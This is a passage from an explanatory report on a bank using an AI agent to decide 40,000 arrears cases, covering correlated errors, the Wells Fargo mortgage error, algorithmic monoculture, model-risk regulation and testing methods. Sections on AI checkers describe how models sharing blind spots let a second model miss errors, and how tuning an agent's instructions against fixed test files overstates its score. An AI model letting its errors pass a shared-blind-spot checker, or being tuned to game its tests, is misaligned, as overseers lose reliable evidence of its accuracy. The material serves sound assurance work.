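Owen's case is easier to catch. If the agent mistakes his brother's loan for income and recommends no change, his account goes into the second row, because he has missed three payments and uploaded new documents. The bank can confirm both facts from its own records, without relying on the agent's reading of the £900. A reviewer then has 12 minutes for his file, enough to open the letter.

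## What changes when one agent handles every case

A reviewer who opens the letter can correct Owen's account, but the agent may have made the same mistake on hundreds of other accounts. People make mistakes too, often more of them, but they don't all make the same one.

Suppose the bank divides the 40,000 accounts equally among 100 caseworkers, 400 each. If each gets 4% of cases wrong, independently of the others, the bank should expect about 1,600 wrong outcomes. The agent gets 2% wrong, or 800, so it is twice as good when judged by total errors.

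The total doesn't show who those customers are. The caseworkers' errors fall on every kind of customer, because they come from tiredness, haste and bad luck. The agent's errors may be correlated, meaning that one cause produces errors in many cases. If the agent misjudges uneven earnings, all 800 could be customers with irregular income. Suppose 2,000 of the accounts belong to such customers. The agent would get 40% of them wrong, while the caseworkers would get 4% wrong, or 80 people. Owen would then be ten times as likely to get a wrong outcome from the agent as from a caseworker, although the agent has halved the bank's overall error rate.

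### How far the total can swing

Correlation also makes the number of errors harder to predict. The variance of the error count, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is:

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

N is the number of cases, and p is the chance that the agent gets any one of them wrong. If errors are independent, the variance of the number of errors is Np(1 − p). The correlation between errors in two cases, r, is 0 if an error in one has no bearing on the other and 1 if the agent always gets both right or both wrong. The formula multiplies r by N − 1 because each case can go wrong together with any of the others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far the number of errors typically falls from the expected 800 (2% of 40,000 cases).

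With N = 40,000 and p = 0.02, Np(1 − p) is 784. If r = 0, the standard deviation is 28, and the bank would nearly always see between 740 and 860 errors. If r = 0.01, the term in square brackets is about 401, and the standard deviation rises to about 561.

A correlation of 0.01 means that when one account is wrong, the chance that another is also wrong rises from 2% to about 3%. The effect is small for any one pair, but it adds up across the roughly 800 million pairs that 40,000 accounts make.

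A correlation of 0.01 could arise if the bank doesn't know how good its version of the agent is. Suppose nine versions in ten would get about 613 accounts wrong and the tenth would get 2,480 wrong. The average is still 800, but the bank runs only one version, so it has a one in ten chance of running the bad one, which does considerably worse than the caseworkers.

A team of caseworkers reduces this risk. Suppose each caseworker has her own habits, so errors among her 400 cases have a correlation of 0.01, but errors by different caseworkers are independent. The standard deviation of the team's total errors would be about 88, because one person's bad habits affect only 1% of the accounts. This comparison somewhat overstates the team's advantage, because real caseworkers aren't fully independent. They attend the same training course and use the same manual, and if the course taught them to count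 every bank transfer as income, they would all make the agent's mistake.

The formula also covers only the total. If the agent wronged the same 800 irregular earners in every run, the variance would be zero, but those customers would be no better off. A bank therefore needs its error rate for each type of customer as well as the overall figure, and a later section explains how to get it.

### Exposure

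Exposure is the number of customers who pass through a faulty process before anyone detects the fault. It equals cases per hour multiplied by hours until detection, capped at the number of cases in the run.

If a team that closes 600 cases a day follows a faulty instruction and somebody notices after five days, the fault has affected 3,000 customers. The bank can correct the instruction before the team reaches the other 37,000. The agent handles about 26,700 cases an hour, so somebody would have to notice within seven minutes to limit the fault to 3,000 customers. After 90 minutes, the agent has finished all 40,000 cases.

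Most of these customers still get the right outcome. If the fault causes errors in 2% of cases, it will harm about 60 of the team's 3,000 customers and 800 of the agent's 40,000. The bank can limit the harm by releasing the recommendations gradually.

Working slowly gives a team some unplanned protection against unclear policy. Two caseworkers may treat similar accounts differently because one counts a transfer from a relative as income and the other doesn't. When they notice, they ask the team leader, who may discover that the policy is unclear. An agent's parallel copies don't compare cases in this way, and if they all misclassify the transfer in the same way, there is no inconsistency to reveal the problem.

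When a team handles the cases, complaints can also arrive in time to protect other customers. Customers whose cases the team closed on Monday may call on Thursday, when most of the accounts are still waiting. After the agent's run, even the first complaint may come too late to protect anyone else. The bank may also receive few complaints. If one in 50 of the 800 wronged customers complained, it would get 16 complaints over several weeks, and staff could easily treat them as separate disputes.

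The bank also loses the benefit of a slow rollout. When it trains offices in a new policy one at a time, it can learn from the first office's mistakes before the others start. An agent can go from serving no customers to serving all of them in an afternoon. The bank can still release the agent in stages, but it has to plan the delays that staff training used to cause.

### Wells Fargo's mortgage calculation

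A fault shared across many cases can last for years. From 2010 to 2018, a calculation error at Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, led it to refuse help to struggling homeowners who qualified for it, and some of them lost their homes. The error was in ordinary software that applied a fixed formula, not in an agent.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury created the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP). It paid mortgage companies $1,000 for each permanent loan modification, a change in terms that helps a borrower keep her home. Wells Fargo joined and had to follow the Treasury's rules, according to a court order in a later class action, *Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (Alsup, 2022). The bank decided who qualified with a software tool that included attorneys' fees in its calculation. HAMP capped those fees, but the borrowers who sued alleged that the tool added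 the cap to the actual fees instead of using it as a limit. In an invented example, a borrower with $1,500 in fees and a $2,000 cap would have been assessed as having $3,500 in fees. The inflated figure made some borrowers seem ineligible.

According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), Wells Fargo became aware of the problem in late 2013. It concluded that the error didn't affect borrowers' chances of a modification, but tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018 it found that the correction hadn't worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers modifications. New controls took effect at the end of April. Wells Fargo agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

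Alicia Hernandez, the named plaintiff in the lawsuit, owned a condominium in New Jersey and defaulted on her mortgage in about 2012 or 2013. The bank denied her a trial loan modification and foreclosed in 2015, more than a year after it first noticed the calculation error. In 2018 it wrote to tell her that the error had caused the refusal, and enclosed a cheque for about $15,000.

The public first heard of the error in August 2018, when the bank disclosed it in a quarterly report, as Fortune (2018) reported at the time. The bank's securities filing, quoted in *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, a page by a plaintiffs' law firm, credits an internal review of the tool with finding it. The bank initially dated the error to between 2010 and 2015. By November it had extended the period to April 2018 and raised the number of customers, according to a second report by Fortune (2018). The count continued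 to rise for years:

| Date | What the figure covers | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2018 | Customers wrongly refused, and those who then lost their homes | 625 and 400 |
| November 2018 | The same two groups, after a revision | 870 and about 545 |
| December 2020 | Foreclosed borrowers covered by the class action | 1,246 |
| December 2022 | Mortgage accounts with an incorrect outcome, including foreclosures | About 3,200 |

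The 1,246 borrowers include 505 in the original settlement and 741 whom the bank identified shortly after the court approved it. The last figure covers a wider group than the others, so it doesn't mean the number of foreclosures more than doubled. Even so, the bank took years to work out whom its formula had harmed. It first set aside $8 million for compensation, but the CFPB later put the cost at about $77.2 million.

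Other faults in the bank's software followed a similar pattern. Alsup cites an error found by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of US national banks. Between March 2013 and October 2014, one of the bank's loan-decision tools miscalculated escrow, the money borrowers set aside for property taxes and insurance, on 76,720 accounts. This led to about 184 wrongly refused modifications, or one for every 417 accounts. If the bank had checked 100 of those accounts at random, it would have had a 79% chance of finding no wrong refusals and could have decided that the error was harmless. According to Inman (2021), the OCC found in 2021 that Wells Fargo's decision tools had contributed to errors that the bank failed to "detect, prevent, and quantify" in good time.

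The mortgage tool dealt with applications over eight years, and the harm built up because detection was so slow. The arrears agent could affect a similar number of customers in a morning. The tool's fault should also have been easier to find, because anyone who read the formula could have seen it, whereas no single line of code contains an agent's tendency to misread a plasterer's bank statements. But a slow, familiar system doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice a fault. Wells Fargo had a team of people, a fixed formula and more than four years after the first warning, and it still didn't fix the problem.

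### The case for one agent

A single agent also has advantages over 100 caseworkers. It can treat like cases alike, whereas two plasterers with identical finances might get different outcomes from two caseworkers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think that algorithms may or may not reduce bias, but that they can certainly make decisions more consistent. They also argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines every outcome than when many do. They are writing about whole markets, but the point seems at least as strong inside a bank, which can examine every decision its agent has made.

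The bank can also rerun the agent. Suppose it discovers that the agent has been counting family loans as income. It corrects the instructions, runs all 40,000 saved files again in 90 minutes and compares the results. If 900 recommendations change, the team of 20 can check them in a day and a half, at 12 minutes each. The caseworkers' 1,600 errors have no common cause, so the bank could find them only by reviewing every file again. This would take the same team 67 working days, and the reviewers would make new mistakes.

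Once the bank knows which customers the agent gets wrong, it can also give their accounts to caseworkers. If all 800 errors are among the 2,000 irregular earners, caseworkers with a 4% error rate would get 80 of those accounts wrong, and the agent would make no errors on the rest. The total falls from 800 to 80 because the agent's errors were correlated. If they had been spread randomly across the run, moving 2,000 accounts to caseworkers would have slightly increased the total.

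All of this depends on the bank discovering the fault. Rerunning the agent without correcting it will probably give the same customers the same wrong outcomes. A correction can also fail, as Wells Fargo's first one did, so a bank needs to confirm that the new version gives the right result on the cases that went wrong. Correcting the agent does not undo harm that customers have already suffered. A later section covers how firms compensate groups of affected customers.

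Consistency also has limits. A language model's answers can vary, and an agent that treats all people with irregular incomes alike could make the wrong decision for every one of them. They might reasonably prefer human caseworkers, with whom each would face the same small chance of an error.

The agent is still the better choice if it makes half as many errors, the errors are no more harmful, and the bank has a good way to find them. If the bank has no good way to find them, the lower error rate is a much weaker reason to choose the agent, because the bank may not know that the agent is wrong about 40% of one group.

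### When many firms use the same models

A customer who gets a bad decision from one lender can usually try another, but this helps less if the second lender's agent makes the same mistake. Researchers call the problem algorithmic monoculture, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) defines as several decision-makers who control access to valued goods relying on the same or similar data or models. It lists lending among the fields where monoculture is increasingly common, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

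Hedden and Raghavan dispute the fear that, in hiring, a shared algorithm will leave some people refused everywhere. If three people apply for two jobs, one will miss out whether or not the employers share an algorithm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) makes the same argument with a mathematical model in which a shared algorithm changes who misses out but not how many, as long as the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan also show that whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on what one assumes about the available algorithms. If every one of them puts some group last, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If none is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group is excluded, while a mixture of algorithms could still exclude one by chance.

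The argument that assumes a fixed number of places is less convincing for credit. A lender doesn't have a set number of loans to hand out, and will usually approve anyone who passes its checks, within the limits of its funding. Hedden and Raghavan accept that with a fixed pass mark, applicants have a better chance when firms use different algorithms. They reply that this assumes extra jobs, but it is much more plausible to assume extra loans.

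But extra loans aren't always good for the borrower. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who can afford a loan and wrongly approve 10% of those who can't, and everyone applies to all five:

| | Five lenders with independent errors | Five lenders with one shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can afford the loan, but all five refuse | 0.001% | 10% |
| Can't afford the loan, but at least one approves | 41% | 10% |

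Five independent lenders will almost never all reject a good borrower, but they give a struggling one five chances to take on a debt she can't repay. If all five use the same model, one wrong rejection can shut a good borrower out everywhere, but a struggling one has in effect only one chance of being wrongly approved. Which arrangement is worse depends on how much harm each mistake does, and for people already in arrears an unaffordable loan may well do more harm than a wrong rejection.

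Monoculture may also reduce the quality of decisions overall. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg, found that firms sharing an algorithm can do worse collectively, even if the algorithm is more accurate in each case, because they all overlook the same good candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on such losses in one model of a hiring market and concluded that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the losses would be in other models, including Kleinberg and Raghavan's.

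Hedden and Raghavan also think lost information is a more serious objection than exclusion. Several different algorithms can correct one another's errors, just as a crowd's average guess is often better than one person's. A single algorithm also tends to favour familiar candidates over untested ones. In lending, this could perpetuate itself, because if every lender refuses people with Owen's pattern of earnings, nobody collects the repayment records that might show they are good customers. Combining several algorithms into one could recover much of the lost information, although Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is practical.

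### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

Lenders could try to avoid a monoculture by buying models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether this would make much difference. They compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had each picked a wrong answer at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

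Models from the same company tended to agree more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If lenders upgrade to better models, their agents may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with competitors' agents.

The 60% applies only when two models answer the same question and both are wrong. The r in the variance formula describes errors in two cases handled by one agent, so a bank can't use the 60% to predict how widely its own error count will vary.

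Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the 20% were presumably unsuited to the job, so the simulation doesn't show that all of them deserved an interview. In another simulation, where each firm could hire one person, firms did best with the latest models even though these had more correlated errors than a random selection, so greater accuracy can outweigh the loss of variety.

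More recent work on forecasting supports the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions about events with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the figures harder to interpret. Possible explanations given in the paper are overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning methods and similar designs.

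Shared errors also make a second model less useful as a check on the agent. If the second model also erred on 2% of cases, independently of the first, it would miss only about 16 of the agent's 800 errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve, and warns that people may rely more on AI oversight just as models come to share more blind spots. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

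These studies used exam questions, forecasts and résumés, so they don't measure how similar real lenders' agents are. Two banks with the same model have different policies, instructions and customer data, so they might well reach different decisions about Owen. They are more likely to make the same mistakes in reading documents, because that task depends most on the model.

### What worries the regulators

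Mills considers system-wide risk the most significant change for the FCA to monitor. He warns that if firms rely on similar models, data and infrastructure providers, they could start to behave alike and fail together, and a change to a widely used model could spread quickly through firms and markets. In his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), the FCA's chief executive said that firms must map and govern their dependence on model providers and other suppliers. He added that the Critical Third Parties regime, which gives UK regulators powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, was becoming "more important than ever".

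These measures seem better suited to outages than to shared misjudgements. If a model provider's service fails, every bank that uses it knows within minutes, and a map of suppliers shows who is affected. If the provider updates its model and the new version starts to count family loans as income, the service keeps running and the banks continue to get plausible recommendations. A map could show which banks use that model, but not which others use a competitor's model that makes the same mistake.

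Suppose Owen has credit cards with three banks, and each has an agent that misreads the £900 from his brother. All three recommend no change, so he gets no help. Each bank has made what looks like an isolated error on one account, and none can see the other two. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI in its own supervision to find patterns and emerging harms across firms. To find this pattern, it would need to compare how different banks treat customers with irregular income and which models they buy.

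## Testing an agent before release and sampling its work afterwards

A bank can test its own agent before release and check samples of the agent's work afterwards. Both provide assurance, meaning evidence that the agent does what the bank claims and stays within its limits. Banks have long tested credit scores and other statistical models this way, which they call model validation. Much of this process also applies to agents, but some of its assumptions don't hold for them.

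### What model validation assumes

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) divides validation into three parts. Reviewers assess whether the model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it as customers and markets change.

To validate a credit score, a lender might take 10,000 old loans that the developers didn't use to build the model and group them by predicted risk. If the model gave 1,000 of the borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 of them should have defaulted. If 90 did, the predicted risk was too low, and the lender needs to adjust the model. This test works because the score is a fixed formula that takes the same fields for every borrower and produces one number, which the lender can compare with whether the borrower later defaulted.

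None of the three assumptions holds for an agent. Its behaviour can change because a supplier may update the language model or the bank may edit the instructions, and even an unchanged agent can give a different answer on a second attempt. Its inputs can also vary because it chooses which documents to fetch.

An agent also produces several outputs, and some can be right while others are wrong. In the invented arrears run, it produces a list of facts about Owen, a recommendation, an explanation and a decision on whether to involve a person. If the agent counts his brother's £900 as income but also overstates his spending by £150 a month, the mistakes cancel out, so it still calculates the correct surplus of £80 and correctly recommends an interest freeze. It would pass a test that scored only the recommendation, although it could easily get the next customer's case wrong.

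In roundtables that the Bank of England (2026) held in late 2025, several participants said that their traditional approach to validation wouldn't be sustainable as generative and agentic AI spread. It relies on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they thought was unworkable for increasingly complex models. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. At a separate meeting, senior heads of model risk described more basic gaps, including in their inventories of AI models (Oliver Wyman, 2025), and a bank can't validate an agent it hasn't recorded.

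### Which agents the guidance covers

The same agent can fall inside one country's model-risk guidance and outside another's.

In the UK, the guidance comes from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, covers all models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought them. *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA's slides for a discussion with firms about AI, also says that SS1/23 applies to all model types. But as published in 2023, SS1/23 applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A smaller lender without that permission could use the same arrears agent and not be covered. The PRA had updated SS1/23 by August 2026.

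According to KPMG (2023), the PRA also expects the documentation of a bought-in model to be detailed enough for the bank to validate its use. Validation may be difficult for a bank that rents a language model from an AI company and knows little about its training data. Such a bank would have to rely more on testing how the model behaves.

For 15 years, US banks worked from a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes software that only applies fixed rules. So if a language model extracts the facts from Owen's letter and a rule engine picks the outcome, SR 26-2 covers neither part, though it does cover an ordinary credit score at the same bank.

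General expectations on risk management and governance still apply despite the exclusion, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, so US banks aren't free to release an untested agent. SR 26-2 itself isn't enforceable, but regulators can act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. An article in American Banker (2026) argues that until regulators go further, bankers themselves will have to sort out many of the concerns about agents.

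Singapore has taken the broadest approach. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, confirms that they cover agents. Firms should have their oversight and risk management systems in place by October 2027, and their testing and other controls by October 2028. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) explains that firms must consider a system's autonomy when they assess its risk, and apply stricter controls to uses such as credit decisions. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

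### Replaying old cases

A bank can test the agent before release by giving it closed cases and comparing its recommendations with what staff decided. The bank has to restore each file to its state on the day of the decision, because later transactions could reveal how the customer's plan turned out.

Staff decisions on old cases contain errors, so scoring an agent against them can understate its accuracy. Suppose caseworkers got 4% of the old cases wrong, the agent gets 2% wrong, and their errors are independent. In 2,000 cases they would disagree on about 117, and the caseworker would be wrong in about two-thirds of those. If the bank treated every staff decision as correct, it would score the agent at 94% instead of 98%.

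A replay can also make a bad agent look good. If a training course once taught staff to count every bank transfer as income, an agent with the same fault would match their decisions and be marked correct. Experienced staff should therefore review every case where the agent and the original staff disagreed, and a sample of those where they agreed, without knowing which answer came from the agent. At 12 minutes each, the 117 disagreements would take about 23 hours.

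The bank could instead look at what happened to each customer, but it only knows the result of the option it chose. If staff gave a customer like Owen reduced payments and he missed the next two, nobody knows whether he would have coped with an interest freeze. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refused, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid. Even a plan the customer keeps up with may have been the wrong one, because he could be borrowing from his family to make the payments.

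Staff can avoid this problem by writing the test files, because they then know the right answers. The bank could write 50 files that each contain a loan from a relative, with different wording and amounts. Such files work well for testing for known mistakes, but they can't reveal a kind of mistake that nobody has thought of.

### Running the same file again

If the agent gets Owen's file wrong one time in ten, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 41% in five attempts (1 − 0.9^5) and 88% in 20.

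The agent can run each of the 2,000 old cases 20 times, a total of 40,000 attempts, in 90 minutes. Staff then need to look only at the cases where the answers differ. The bank could also change details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the documents or the spelling in a letter. If an answer changes when Owen's invoices come before his bank statements, the bank shouldn't rely on it.

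### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two copies of a file that differ in one attribute, such as the customer's sex or a name that suggests ethnicity. If the attribute shouldn't affect the outcome, both copies should get the same recommendation.

Suppose the bank makes 1,000 pairs with a man's name on one copy and a woman's on the other. The agent treats both the same in 945 pairs, offers the man more help in 40 and offers the woman more help in 15. Because its answers vary between attempts, some pairs would differ even if the names were identical, but those differences should favour men and women about equally often. If the agent had no bias, a split of 40 to 15 or wider would occur about once in 1,000 tests.

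In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang took real mortgage applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked several language models for a lending decision. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical white applicants, especially when the credit score was low or the loan risky. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

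Newer models have replaced those in the experiment, so the results are weak evidence about any agent a bank might buy today. The remedy may not be reliable either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks tested language models that screened job applicants. Instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests, but when they added realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, this time in favour of Black and female candidates. A bank should therefore run matched pairs on its own agent, with its own instructions and complete files, and shouldn't assume it knows which group will lose out.

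Some pairs should get different answers. If one version of Owen's letter says he has just started cancer treatment, the agent should refer that version to a specialist. An agent that ignored letters would treat every pair of names alike but fail to make this referral.

Matched pairs can't show whether the agent handles irregular earners worse than salaried customers, because changing the pattern of Owen's income also changes facts that the right answer depends on. The bank has to measure the agent's errors in each group instead. The FCA found that firms using AI responsibly test outcomes across different customer characteristics and scenarios, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

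### Shadow mode and staged release

In shadow mode, the agent works on live cases but its output has no effect. Staff decide the same cases without seeing its recommendations, and the bank compares those recommendations with the staff's decisions. If each case takes 40 minutes, a team of 20 people working six hours a day could decide 180 cases a day, so a four-week trial would give 3,600 comparisons.

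Testing the agent on live cases can reveal problems that a replay of old files would miss, because those files are already complete. In a live case, the customer's permission to share data may have lapsed, or the transaction feed may be a day late. The bank can also find out whether its systems can handle seven cases a second.

But nobody acts on the agent's output, so shadow mode can't show whether customers would keep up with its plans or whether reviewers would defer to it. It also can't fully test an agent that asks customers questions. If the agent produces a question for Owen about the £900, the bank has to either send it to him or guess his reply.

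The next step is a staged release, in which the agent's recommendations take effect for a limited number of customers at first. SR 26-2 suggests limits on the use of conventional models that a bank needs before it has finished validating them, and such limits are at least as useful for agents. Code should limit the number of cases rather than the number of days, because an agent that finishes the whole run in 90 minutes could process every case in a one-day pilot.

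Suppose the bank releases 400 recommendations, then 4,000, then the rest. If the agent gets 2% of cases wrong, the first stage will affect about eight customers, compared with 800 if the bank released all 40,000 at once. The team of 20 can check all 400 in less than a day, before or after they take effect. Some problems take longer to emerge. For example, a customer with an unaffordable plan may not miss a payment for a month. The bank therefore has to decide how long to wait before each stage, and what to do for the other 39,600 customers in the meantime.

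A bank that starts with its easiest accounts limits the harm but learns little about how the agent will handle the hard ones. If the first 400 customers all have a salary and one missed payment, the bank won't learn how the agent treats someone with an irregular income, such as a self-employed plasterer.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the 40,000 accounts after release, chosen at random, and find no errors. The check takes 60 hours, or half a day for the team.

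If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 5% at an error rate of 1%, and lower at higher rates. A bank that finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases checked.

Even though the sample of 300 contained no errors, as many as 400 customers, or 1% of the run, could have got the wrong outcome. To lower that limit to 40 customers, the bank would need to check 3,000 cases and find no errors, which would take the team five days. If the sample of 300 had contained three errors, the upper limit would be about 2.6%, or just over 1,000 customers.

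The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the files they check. If they notice only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives a limit of about 500 customers instead of 400. Planting errors, as described earlier, is one way to estimate the share that reviewers notice.

A bank that reviews only flagged cases should also review a random sample of the rest. In the earlier example, the rules flagged 2,000 accounts but left 300 errors among the other 38,000. A sample of 300 unflagged accounts would contain two or three errors on average, but it would have a 9% chance of containing none. The bank should therefore repeat the check on every run before deciding that its rules work.

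### When a whole group goes wrong

Suppose 80 of the customers in arrears work for credit unions, which also make loans. The agent reads the employer's name on their monthly pay, treats the money as borrowing and wrongly concludes that none of the 80 has any income.

These customers are 0.2% of the run, so a random sample of 300 accounts has about a 55% chance (0.998^300) of missing them entirely. There is a 33% chance that the sample includes just one, which the bank might treat as a one-off error, and only about a 12% chance that it includes two or more, enough to suggest a pattern.

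This is consistent with the earlier calculation, since 80 errors is well below the limit of 400. The bank could correctly report an error rate below 1% even though everyone in the group got the wrong outcome.

Sampling by customer group (stratified sampling) makes the problem much easier to find. If the bank already treats credit-union staff as a group, it can check 30 of the 80. A fault affecting all of them would show up in the first file. If the fault affected only eight of the 80, a sample of 30 would still miss it just about 2% of the time.

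This is also how a bank can get an error rate for each type of customer. The previous section had 2,000 irregular earners, with a 40% error rate, among the 40,000 accounts. Suppose the bank checks 150 of them and 150 of everyone else, and finds 60 errors in the first group and none in the second. It shouldn't report an error rate of 20% (60 out of 300), because it has deliberately checked too many irregular earners. It should weight each group by its size:

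(2,000 × 40% + 38,000 × 0%) ÷ 40,000 = 2%

The drawback is a less precise result for the larger group. With only 150 clean cases, the upper limit for the other 38,000 is about 2%, or roughly 750 people.

### Groups nobody thought of

Stratified sampling reliably covers a group only if somebody thinks to include it. A bank would probably sample self-employed customers, older customers and those with a known illness, but it would be unlikely to think of customers whose employer's name looks like a lender's.

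The bank also can't sample every possible group of customers. If it records 20 yes-or-no facts about each customer, there are 1,140 ways to pick three of those facts and more than a million possible combinations of answers to all 20. Most of those combinations would match no customers. The fact that matters may not even be recorded. For example, banks don't usually record whether a customer's employer has a confusing name.

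The bank can partly solve this by choosing which cases to sample based on what the agent did. Code could compare the income the agent recorded for each customer with her total regular monthly deposits, then send the cases with the largest differences to staff. The credit-union employees would stand out because the agent recorded no income for them despite their regular deposits. The code could also flag cases that took far more steps than usual or produced a recommendation sharply different from the customer's last one. Staff can find an affected group this way without knowing who is in it, but only if the fault leaves a trace that the code can measure.

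Some of the sample should still be random, because that is the only part in which every customer has a known chance of selection. Repeated random checks are also more likely to find a fault that persists. If the same fault continues for six monthly runs and the bank checks 300 new random accounts each time, the chance of missing all 80 affected customers in every run is less than 3%. But by then those customers could have had the wrong outcome for half a year.

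### A second AI as checker

A second AI model can read all 40,000 files. Suppose the agent makes 800 errors, and the second model flags 60% of those and 3% of the correct recommendations. Staff would then have 480 real errors and about 1,180 false alarms to review, which would take them less than three days. If they spent the same time on randomly chosen accounts, they would find only about 33 errors.

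A checker is therefore a good way to find errors, but its approval is much weaker evidence that a recommendation is right. In this example, it would pass 320 wrong recommendations, possibly all with the same cause. For instance, it might catch 480 arithmetic errors but miss all 320 cases in which the agent counted a family loan as income. As the previous section described, models often share mistakes even when they come from different companies.

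The bank should therefore measure the checker's performance separately for each kind of error, using real mistakes that staff have found. These should include mistakes found without the checker's help, because otherwise the test would exclude the ones it misses. Staff also need to check a random sample of the cases it passed.

The bank can make the checker more independent by giving it a different task from the agent's. A checker that sees the agent's recommendation and a fluent explanation of Owen's £230 surplus may just agree. It would be better to give the checker the original documents and ask it to list every payment that might not be income. Ordinary code catches some errors better than any language model. The comparison with regular deposits would find the credit-union staff even if every model mistook their employer for a lender.

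A second model used as a checker could also help find groups nobody thought of. If 60 of its objections involved credit-union employees, staff would quickly see the pattern, but only if the checker had read those payments correctly.

### When to test again

Test results apply to the version that the bank tested. In a speech in October 2026, the FCA said that agentic systems need "continuous, conditional assurance", as The Paypers (2026) reports. One way to put this into practice is to approve an agent for a particular model, set of instructions, policy and type of customer. If one of these changes, the bank has to decide which tests to repeat:

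| What has changed | What to test again |
| --- | --- |
| A threshold in the rule engine | Rerun the engine on the saved facts and check the accounts whose outcome changes |
| The agent's instructions, or a policy that the language model interprets | Replay, repeated runs and matched pairs |
| A tool or source of data | Replay, including cases with missing, old or conflicting data |
| The language model | Everything, including shadow mode and a staged release |
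| The customers | New samples, with extra cases from groups that have grown |

A change to the threshold is the easiest to test because it doesn't affect how the agent reads documents. If the bank raises the surplus required for reduced payments from £90 to £100, it can calculate exactly which customers will get a different recommendation. The effect of adding a sentence to the instructions is harder to predict. If the bank tells the agent to ignore transfers from relatives, the agent might also start to ignore the wages of someone who works for her father.

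A new model can change which customers get the wrong outcome without changing the average score. Suppose the old and new versions each get 40 of the 2,000 test cases wrong, but only ten of those cases are the same. The error rate hasn't changed, but the new version gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right. The bank should look at these 30 cases before it accepts the new version, because they may have something in common.

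Small changes can also add up. According to KPMG, the PRA expects banks to assess the combined effect of a model's automatic recalibrations over a long enough period, and the same check would help with edits to an agent's instructions. Ten edits that each changed 0.5% of recommendations could together change as many as 5%, even if none looked important. A bank should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one it originally approved.

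If developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same 2,000 test files, its score will overstate how well it does on new ones. The bank should keep some test files that the developers never see and replace them regularly.

Suppliers can change a model without asking the bank. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the FCA found that responsible firms manage their suppliers so that they can anticipate and plan for updates. A bank could negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version until it has tested the next one.

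Mills thinks outcome testing is harder where models change quickly, and he counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. A bank that put each one through a four-week shadow trial would be testing almost continuously. A bank can reasonably skip most upgrades if its current version works well, but it has to switch when the supplier withdraws the old model, so it needs test files and trained reviewers ready before that happens.

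## Keeping records, watching a run and stopping it

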